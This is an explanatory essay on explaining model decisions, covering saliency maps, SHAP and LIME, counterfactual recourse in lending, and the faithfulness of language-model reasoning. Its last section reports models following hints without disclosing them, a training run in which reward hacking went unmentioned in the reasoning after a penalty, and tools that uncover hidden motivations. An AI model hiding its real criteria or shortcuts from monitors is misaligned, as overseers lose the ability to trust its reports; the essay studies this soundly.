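When the input is a chest X-ray, an attribution method gives each pixel or patch a number, and software displays the numbers as colours over the image. A radiologist might see a red area over the upper left lung and take it to be where the model found signs of a tumour.

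The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the tumour score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. Integrated gradients compares the image with a reference, often an all-black one. It moves from the reference to the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. Like SHAP values, the results add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's. Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It combines the patterns detected by a late layer of the network, weighting each by how strongly it affects the score. LIME can also make heat maps, by greying out patches of the image and fitting its simple model to the results.

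Doctors and developers hope that a heat map will show when a model has used the wrong part of an image. Hospitals often stamp marks on X-rays, and if one hospital treats sicker patients, a model may learn to read its mark instead of the lungs. The heat map would reveal this by showing red over the mark. A red area over the lung is harder to interpret, because it shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. That could be a nodule, or a drain that a surgeon inserted after the diagnosis.

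### Heat maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that describes the network's reasoning should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much the same after the researchers had scrambled the layers nearest the output. These last two methods largely traced the edges of objects in the image, which viewers find convincing regardless of what the network has learned.

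Arun and colleagues (2021) applied a test of this kind to heat maps for chest X-rays, and also checked whether the maps located the disease and gave repeatable results. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the checks.

The randomisation test assumes that scrambling the upper layers should alter the map substantially. Binder and colleagues (2023) disputed this because the lower layers remain intact, and the parts of an image that strongly activate them tend to influence the output even after the scrambling, so a faithful map might change only partly. They also showed that maps with no useful information can score well, since random noise differs from one run to the next, so passing the test is not evidence that a heat map is right. These objections make the test less useful for ranking methods, but they do less to defend a map that hardly changes when everything the upper layers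 had learned is lost.

### Different methods, different reasons

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

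For Model B, LIME gives a missed payment a weight of −10 when its copies are close to the applicant. Multiplying LIME's weights by the applicant's differences from the reference applicant gives −5 for income, −8 for savings and −10 for the missed payment. SHAP gives −5, −13 and −5. The main reason is therefore the missed payment under LIME but savings under SHAP, even though both calculations are correct.

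Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is right is usually the wrong question, because each method defines importance through its own mathematical choices, such as the reference and the range of altered copies. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report these choices. This is a fair defence of the methods as mathematics, but it is less help to an applicant, who receives one list and cannot know that another respectable method would have produced a different one. The bank picks the method, and could choose the one whose reasons customers are least likely to dispute.

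Some disagreement would remain even if every bank used SHAP. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, such as declared income and monthly salary deposits. A learning algorithm can put most of the weight on either one with nearly equal accuracy, and a small change in the training data may decide which. If retraining shifts the weight, a faithful ranking has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable. According to the paper, this is not a flaw in SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. But the main reason for refusing an applicant could change from income to salary deposits after a routine update, even if the score hardly moved.

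### Predicting the effect of a change

People usually want to use an attribution to make predictions. For example, an applicant who sees −5 for income expects a higher income to help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, such inferences can fail to do better than guessing.

An invented model C illustrates the argument. It treats savings and missed payments as model A does and, like model A, gives 20 points for an income of 40 and 25 points for an income of 50. Between those incomes, however, its points fall to 10 at an income of 45 and then climb again. The applicant scores 18 under both models, and SHAP gives income −5 under both because it compares only the points at incomes of 40 and 50. If the applicant's income rises to 45, model A raises the score to 20.5, while model C lowers it to 8.

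The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average reference score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build models that behave in any two chosen ways near the applicant and still receive the same attribution. For example, the score can rise with income in one model and fall with income in the other.

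Suppose a rule for reading attributions catches, for any model, at least 80% of cases in which a higher income would lower the score. Their result implies that the same rule must give a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some models in which a higher income would raise the score. Raising an alarm at random 80% of the time, without looking at the attribution, would do equally well.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the reference includes values outside the range of interest, so the proof covers income but not a yes-or-no feature. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes shapes like model C's, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of plain weighted sums. The theorem no longer applies if the lender forces the score never to fall as income rises and tells applicants so.

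To test whether the theorem matters for real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (one on credit approval) and three of them image sets. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which focus on the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

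Their results weaken the inference in the clinical trial study. An eligibility rule can have a Shapley value near zero even if it had an effect, because its effects in different combinations of rules can cancel out.

Defenders of SHAP can answer that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. Lundberg and Lee describe it as an account of how the model gets from a base value to the score, and it does divide the difference between the two exactly among the inputs. They are right, but attributions lose much of their appeal if they don't predict the effect of a change. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more favourable, rating exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for leaving out only features that don't. LIME gets 2 on each. The scores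 are their own judgements from the literature and compare ten methods with one another, so SHAP's top marks do not contradict a proof that its values can mislead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first and then testing it by running the model. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can raise the income in the application and run the model again. It is harder to test whether a model with limited steepness reacts to a small change in any of ten pixels. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions better than a search through a whole image.

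### Why the model has to be simple

In 2025, Günther and colleagues asked more generally whether readers learn anything about the model from an explanation that they did not already know from the score. Faithfulness does not guarantee this. "Your application was refused because your score was 18" is perfectly faithful but adds nothing for someone who knows the score.

Günther and colleagues' definition starts with all the models that the bank might be using, as far as the reader knows. The score rules out every model that would have given the applicant a different one. The explanation then rules out some of the rest. It is informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less flexible than the group left by the score alone. Günther and colleagues measure a group's flexibility by how well it can fit labels assigned at random.

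The loan example shows why an attribution may rule out less than it seems to. Consider this rule, which has no special treatment of low savings:

score = 0.5 × income + 3.25 × savings − 5 × missed payments − 10

This rule gives the applicant 18 and the reference applicant 41, and its attributions are −5, −13 and −5, the same as model B's. But the two models can reach different decisions about other people. Someone with an income of 40, savings of 6 and one missed payment scores 32 under model B and gets the loan, but scores 24.5 under this rule and does not.

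If the model could only be one of a few simple rules, an attribution would still rule some of them out. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative if the reader knows that the model is a decision tree with a limited number of levels, but uninformative if the tree may have any number of levels. The values depend on the model's average output and on how it treats people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can produce the same values and still treat almost everyone else in any way. Gradients are also uninformative for smooth models unless there is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

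These proofs assume the software computes every attribution exactly, so they do not depend on sampling errors or a dishonest bank. They also consider one explanation at a time, but collecting more explanations does not help if each is uninformative.

One objection is that an explanation of a single decision need not reveal anything about other decisions. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method explains a decision by examining how the model treats other inputs, so the explanation should contain some information about them. The reply seems right for an applicant who plans to apply again or a regulator looking for a pattern, but it is weaker for someone who only wants to know how one score differs from another.

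In practice, credit models fall between the extremes. A gradient-boosted model might add up 500 trees with six levels each. In principle, a programmer could rewrite it as one tree with at most 3,000 levels, so the theorem for limited trees applies. But its proof guarantees some information only when one measures flexibility on an astronomically large number of cases, so the guarantee is of little practical use to a bank. Günther and colleagues accept that their definition cannot yet measure how much an explanation tells its reader. They still conclude that current methods are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That demand is reasonable, though the theorems alone do not show how simple a model must be.

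Their 2026 paper works out such guarantees for SHAP, and the provider would pass them on to users in an "explanation card". SHAP values become informative if they stay nearly constant across a region that contains real people and the provider states how large that region is. But even stable values can mislead. In a heart disease example, the SHAP values for age rise with age among 50 similar patients, but increasing only the age of one of these patients lowers that patient's predicted risk. The SHAP values for the other features also change with age, and a chart of the age values alone doesn't show this. Günther and colleagues note that such a chart is exactly right for a model that simply adds up separate contributions from each feature.

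### Looking for a wrong criterion

An attribution is better evidence that a model uses a feature than that it doesn't. If a model ignores a feature, the exact SHAP values computed by the usual software are zero for that feature. A nonzero value for neighbourhood therefore proves that the model uses neighbourhood somewhere, which may be all an objecting applicant needs to know. A value of zero proves much less, because the effects of neighbourhood may have cancelled out or other features may have supplied the same information.

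Developers looking for faults in their own models can tolerate this imbalance, as the example of the religious posts suggests, but an auditor who wants to clear a lender of suspicion cannot. The auditor also faces the risk of deliberate concealment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes research showing that a developer can make SHAP and LIME hide discrimination. A better way to test whether neighbourhood affects refusals is to change the neighbourhood on many applications, along with the features that could stand in for it, and count how many decisions change.

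## Explaining by what would have changed the outcome

Changing an application and running the model again can serve as an explanation as well as a test. If the model approves the refused applicant once savings reach 10,000, the bank can tell the applicant so. A counterfactual explanation like this one names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. It suits people who want to know the effect of a change, because the bank has tried that change on the model. Attributions often fail to predict such effects.

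Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method for automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They argue that a refused applicant gains little from an account of a model's inner workings, which may involve millions of interacting numbers, and can do more with a single sentence like this one. The sentence may also expose a mistake, for instance if the applicant actually earns £45,000.

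### Finding the nearest approved applicant

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an imaginary applicant whom the model would approve and who differs as little as possible from the real one. Wachter and colleagues look for the features *x′* that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* stands for the real applicant's features, *f*(*x′*) for the imaginary applicant's score, *y′* for the score needed and *d* for the distance between the two applicants. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises changes to the application. The program finds the best *x′* for a small λ, then repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to *y′*.

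In the loan example, the applicant has an income of 40, savings of 4 and one missed payment, and needs 12 more points to reach the threshold of 30. Several changes are worth trying:

| Change to the application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of 5 | 20, refused | 30, approved |
| Savings of 10 | 30, approved | 40, approved |
| Income of 64 | 30, approved | 30, approved |
| No missed payment | 28, refused | 28, refused |
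| No missed payment and savings of 5 | 30, approved | 30, approved |

Savings of 5 are enough under model B because it stops counting missed payments once savings reach 5. The two models gave this applicant the same score, but one requires six times as much extra saving as the other.

Under model A, the applicant could save 6,000 more or earn 24,000 more. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between people's values and the median, and then adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is 12,000 for income and 2,000 for savings. Earning more is then a distance of 2 and saving more is a distance of 3, so the bank recommends earning more. At another bank, where the deviations are 8,000 and 3,000, the distances are 3 and 2, so that bank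 recommends that the same applicant save more.

A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test score, then asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the answer included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the test score rose to 34.9.

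For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to White, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

Even a sensible statistical distance measures how much applicants differ from one another, which may have little to do with how hard a change is for one of them. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether people prefer nearer options. They asked 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan to imagine that an AI system had refused them, and showed each person five sets of changes. Participants were no more willing to accept nearer sets than farther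 ones. They were most willing to act on the nearest sets, but among the rest, their willingness to act did not vary with distance. Some of the features, such as whether the person used LinkedIn, were odd grounds for a loan decision, so the result is stronger evidence against the usual measures of distance than against the idea that people prefer less effort.

### Who picks the counterfactual

Every approved row in the table is a true counterfactual, but the applicant may hear only one. If a bank with model B recommends savings of 5, the applicant never learns that the missed payment counted. That would matter a great deal if the bank's own error had caused the missed payment.

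Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired either if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure, but only the counterfactual about race gives Kenji grounds for complaint.

The bank can also choose which favourable outcome to explain. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have secured a cheaper one.

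Giving people several counterfactuals helps to some extent. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants played career counsellors to students who had failed to get an internship. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, trying to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants could see the course timetable, but the algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about it.

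A single counterfactual led to about as many successful applications as a plain list of the features that had most affected the decision, and two counterfactuals led to more. But when the timetable clashed with the recommended courses, students were accepted later with one or two counterfactuals than with the plain list. Participants' comments suggest that this was because counterfactuals led most of them to concentrate on getting the student accepted and pay less attention to speed. They still liked the plain list least.

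Each additional counterfactual also reveals more of the model. An applicant who guesses that model A's score is a weighted sum can work out from two of the approved rows that 1,000 of savings counts as much as 4,000 of income. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to avoid methods that expose their models in this way.

### From a counterfactual to recourse

Recourse is what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision. Many counterfactuals do not provide it, since nobody can become younger or undo a missed payment. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) therefore search only among changes that a person could make, and call the resulting list a flipset. If the flipset is empty, the person has no recourse. Under model A, someone with the applicant's record who lives on a fixed pension and cannot save would have no recourse, because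 even a corrected payment record would raise the score only to 28. Ustun and colleagues argue that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, and that audits can check whether they do.

A feasible change may still not work as expected. A counterfactual holds every other feature fixed, but changing one feature in real life often changes others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income resets their length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If the applicant waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and a smaller increase in income than the counterfactual specified may be enough.

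Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case with numbers. A lender approves an applicant when

salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which comes to $200,000. The obvious counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches $225,000. The counterfactual about salary asked for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

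Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the recommended change is guaranteed to produce the expected result only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the easiest action that would produce the result, instead of the most similar applicant who would get that result, and using a causal model to predict how each action would affect all the features. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model, partly because one is hard to build. Another reason is that counterfactuals help people look for errors in their data, and a wrong income figure doesn't make the savings figure wrong. That reason is sound for checking records, but it doesn't help an applicant plan what to do next.

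Recourse can also get an applicant approved without making the loan any safer. The applicant could borrow 6,000 from a relative, show the bank savings of 10,000 and return the money the next day. Even honest efforts can lead to more wrong decisions. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's errors with and without recourse, and finds that recourse increases them in many plausible situations. Recourse tends to move people to where the outcome is more uncertain. In lending, someone who makes the smallest sufficient change ends up just above the threshold, among the borrowers the bank was least sure about approving.

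### What applicants assume

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues examine what people read into a counterfactual. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whom a bank advises to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would take her two years. Her plan relies on two assumptions:

- More of the same change still works, so a balance of $16,000 would also get her the loan.
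- The advice survives other changes, so it will still hold when she is 34 and earns more.

She may also assume that similar people get similar advice, and tell a friend of the same age and income to save the same amount.

In a complex model, all of these can be false. Günther and colleagues show this with a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees) trained to predict income from census data. In one counterfactual, the recommended increase in working hours leads to a favourable prediction, but a larger increase brings back the unfavourable one. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar possibility in lending, where a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more.

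The assumptions can also fail for simple models, because the nearest counterfactual lies at the threshold. Under model A, savings of 10 give the applicant exactly 30 points, so any fall in income would lead to another refusal. Model B is more fragile, because if savings fall from 5 to 4.9, the missed payment counts again and the score drops from 30 to 19.8.

The bank may also change the model. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, so advice may be out of date by the time an applicant has followed it. They report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, obliging the bank to approve anyone who makes the recommended change. This would protect applicants, but the bank would sometimes have to lend under a rule it had dropped for being inaccurate.

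### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues' explanation cards can be used for counterfactuals as well as SHAP, in which case they state the limits within which the advice holds. Under model A, for example, the bank could recommend savings of 12 instead of 10, which would give the applicant 34 points. It could then guarantee approval as long as savings stay above 11, income stays above 36 and the applicant misses no more payments. The applicant has to save 2,000 more, but the advice leaves room for some bad luck.

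If the model is a single decision tree, the provider can read the limits directly from it. A tree applies a series of tests to individual features, such as whether savings exceed a certain amount, and everyone with the same test results gets the same decision. The provider follows the counterfactual through the tree and records the result of each test. These results define a region in which the tree approves everyone. To find who else could use the advice, the provider does the same for the real applicant, whose results define a region in which the tree refuses everyone. The provider then keeps the part of that region where the recommended change leads to approval.

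Günther and colleagues' loan card comes from a decision tree trained on pre-euro German credit records. It advises a refused applicant with no savings to open a savings account and save 100 Deutsche marks (DM). The advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans would not affect it, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. According to the card, applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and can follow the same advice.

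The condition about the checking account would surprise most loan officers, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have mentioned it. The stated limits also make the counterfactual informative, as Günther and colleagues defined the term in 2025, because they rule out models that behave differently anywhere within them.

The SHAP card helps a doctor judge whether the heart disease chart described earlier, which plots SHAP values against age, is misleading. The software varies each patient's age while keeping everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the chart as showing roughly how age affects the prediction for such patients if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

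Disclosing on a card that an explanation is fragile does not make it robust. If a counterfactual holds only within a tiny region, the applicant learns that the advice is nearly useless but gets nothing better to follow. Both published cards for counterfactuals come from single decision trees, and a lender with a neural network would need another way to establish the limits within which a counterfactual holds. Applicants also have to trust the bank's figures, because they cannot inspect the model. Günther and colleagues leave testing whether cards reduce misunderstandings to future studies.

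### The rule behind the advice

Counterfactual advice takes the bank's rule as given and shows the applicant how to adapt to it. Huang and Grote observe that recourse presumes a cooperative relationship in which the applicant sees no problem with the decision, whereas someone who contests a decision starts by suspecting it was wrong. The two purposes usually call for different counterfactuals, because useful advice is about things people can change, such as their savings, while complaints of discrimination tend to be about things they can't, such as race or age. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would also help people contest decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has since drawn on the idea, but a counterfactual chosen as advice may not include anything the applicant could contest.

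People who receive such advice seem to notice that it lacks justification. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied how lay people understand different kinds of counterfactual explanation and found an unmet need for the explanations to be justified.

The refused applicant may have good reason to ask for a justification. If the bank caused the missed payment, the applicant would need only 5,000 in savings under model A once the record was corrected. An applicant who instead follows the advice to reach 10,000 saves 5,000 more than necessary and leaves the bank's mistake on file.

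## The reasons language models give for their decisions

A counterfactual doesn't tell a refused applicant why savings should matter, but a language model readily gives a reason. It might refuse the loan and add that savings of 4,000 leave little cushion against a lost job, especially for someone who recently missed a payment. This explanation is plausible, and a loan officer could have written it. But the model could have produced the same explanation even if it had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, in which case the explanation would not be faithful.

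*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers, from natural language explanations, which are free-form accounts of an answer. A bank can get a natural language explanation by asking the model for its reasons after the decision.

### How the reasons arise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it converts all the text so far into long lists of numbers, uses them to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the text.

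If the bank asks for reasons after the model has written "refused", the explanation cannot have contributed to the refusal. The model continues the text with words that plausibly follow a refusal. It could in principle use the numbers behind the decision, which are still available. But training mostly favours explanations that resemble human ones or that human raters like, and developers rarely check whether the explanations match the calculation behind the decision.

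Reasoning that comes before the answer can affect it, because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. Developers of reasoning models encourage this by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. The reward favours reasoning that helps the model reach that answer, whether or not it records everything that influenced the model. The loan application also remains in the input, so a postcode in it can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

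*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt *P* to the answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought *C* (*P* → *C* → *A*), while in a shortcut it does so directly (*P* → *A*). Under the paper's two conditions, the reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, and it must be necessary, meaning that the model doesn't get the answer straight from the prompt and write matching reasons alongside.

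Even reasoning that meets both conditions can leave out a criterion that influenced the decision. For example, the model might call savings of 4,000 "adequate" for applicants from one neighbourhood and "thin" for those from another, and decide accordingly. The decision follows from the reasoning, but the applicant's neighbourhood influenced that reasoning without appearing in it.

### Inserting a cue

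The most common test of faithfulness uses a cue that should not affect the answer. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with the cue added, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. They then count how often the model's stated reasons mention the cue.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the position of the answers formed a pattern. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended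 to be longer, so the length of a model's reasoning does not show that it is honest.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. The kind of hint also mattered:

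| Hint | Disclosed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

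These percentages depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. For the main figures, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a looser method, which counted any telltale phrase as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges. By that method, the disclosure rate was 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. The reasoning therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but by the stricter measure it treated the professor's opinion as grounds for the answer only about half the time.

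DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a model's reasons are complete in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can act on a consideration and give a fluent explanation that omits it.

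The omissions may also be selective. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model making lending decisions might likewise fail to disclose that it used a helpful but objectionable shortcut, such as a postcode.

An applicant would probably see even less, because companies often show only the final answer. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, a cruder measure than the judge. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats disclosure in the reasoning and disclosure in the answer as separate things to measure. A bank that wants to audit its model should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the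 letter to the applicant.

### Altering the reasoning

Another test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half was probably unnecessary. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the answer depended on something other than the meaning. The answers depended on the reasoning substantially more in some tasks than in others.

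A tester could change "savings of 4,000" to "savings of 40,000" in the model's reasoning about the refused loan and let the model continue. If it still refuses, the remark about savings may not have affected the decision. But the model might also have corrected the figure from the application, which is still in its input, so the tester would need to repeat the test with the application changed to match.

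The two tests detect different faults. A model that describes the same savings less favourably because of a postcode would pass the alteration test, since its decision follows from what it wrote, but swapping the postcode would reveal the postcode's influence. A model might also mention every cue that testers insert and still write reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

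If a model's reasoning reveals a bad criterion, a developer may be tempted to train the model not to write it down. An accident at Google indicates how this can go wrong. Models in training sometimes get a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

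Google later analysed the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned the marks, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

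*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lender should be equally cautious, because penalising every rationale that mentions a postcode may produce a model that still uses postcodes but no longer mentions them. Penalising decisions that change with the postcode would address the use of postcodes directly.

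### When stated reasoning is good evidence

The reasoning a model writes is still useful despite these limits. Like a nonzero attribution, a stated reason is more informative when it reveals a bad criterion than when it does not. If a model writes that it is marking an applicant down for their neighbourhood, the bank has good cause to investigate, regardless of how often models disclose their criteria on average.

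Incomplete disclosure is also less of a problem for an auditor looking for a pattern. Suppose a model relies on neighbourhood in 20 cases and discloses this 40% of the time. If the disclosures are independent, the chance that all 20 rationales omit it is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. An auditor who reads all 20 would almost certainly find the problem, although on average 12 of the 20 applicants would receive a rationale that omitted it. The calculation fails if the model systematically omits a particular criterion, and Young's results for different hints suggest that this is possible.

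*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, because this monitoring is promising even though it will miss some misbehaviour. Young also describes Baker and colleagues' argument that a model's reasoning can be informative about its behaviour even if it doesn't perfectly mirror the internal computation.

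A model's written reasoning is the best evidence of how it reached a decision when the task requires that reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token, so for a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does when adding up 40 transactions on paper. It can follow a professor's hint on a multiple-choice question without doing this, which is a fair objection to using hint tests to judge reasoning in general. But many decisions about people don't require written reasoning either. A model can form an impression of a job application without writing anything, so its decision may not depend on the rationale it writes.

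As models improve, fewer tasks may require written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

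### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers have therefore tried to examine the lists of numbers inside the model, called activations, instead of relying on its stated reasons. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about these activations. This training requires many examples of activations paired with correct answers, but researchers seldom know what an activation represents.

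Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, avoid the need for correct answers. They use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate *R*(*z*) of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

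‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, so to check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

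One of their experiments closely resembles a decision with a hidden criterion. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's text did. The researchers then edited that text so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The text therefore described something that affected the answer, at least in this artificial setting.

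Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a harder test, in which an automated investigator without access to the training data had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The motivation was behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The investigator found it 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

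The texts also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they have no such record of the model's reasoning, so they look for corroboration of claims about it from other methods.

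This pattern of errors is a problem for a refused applicant. A general theme, such as doubts about the applicant's background, is too vague to contest, and the details that matter, such as whether the model used postcode or age, are the most likely to be wrong. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, and a bank cannot use it on a supplier's model without access to the activations.

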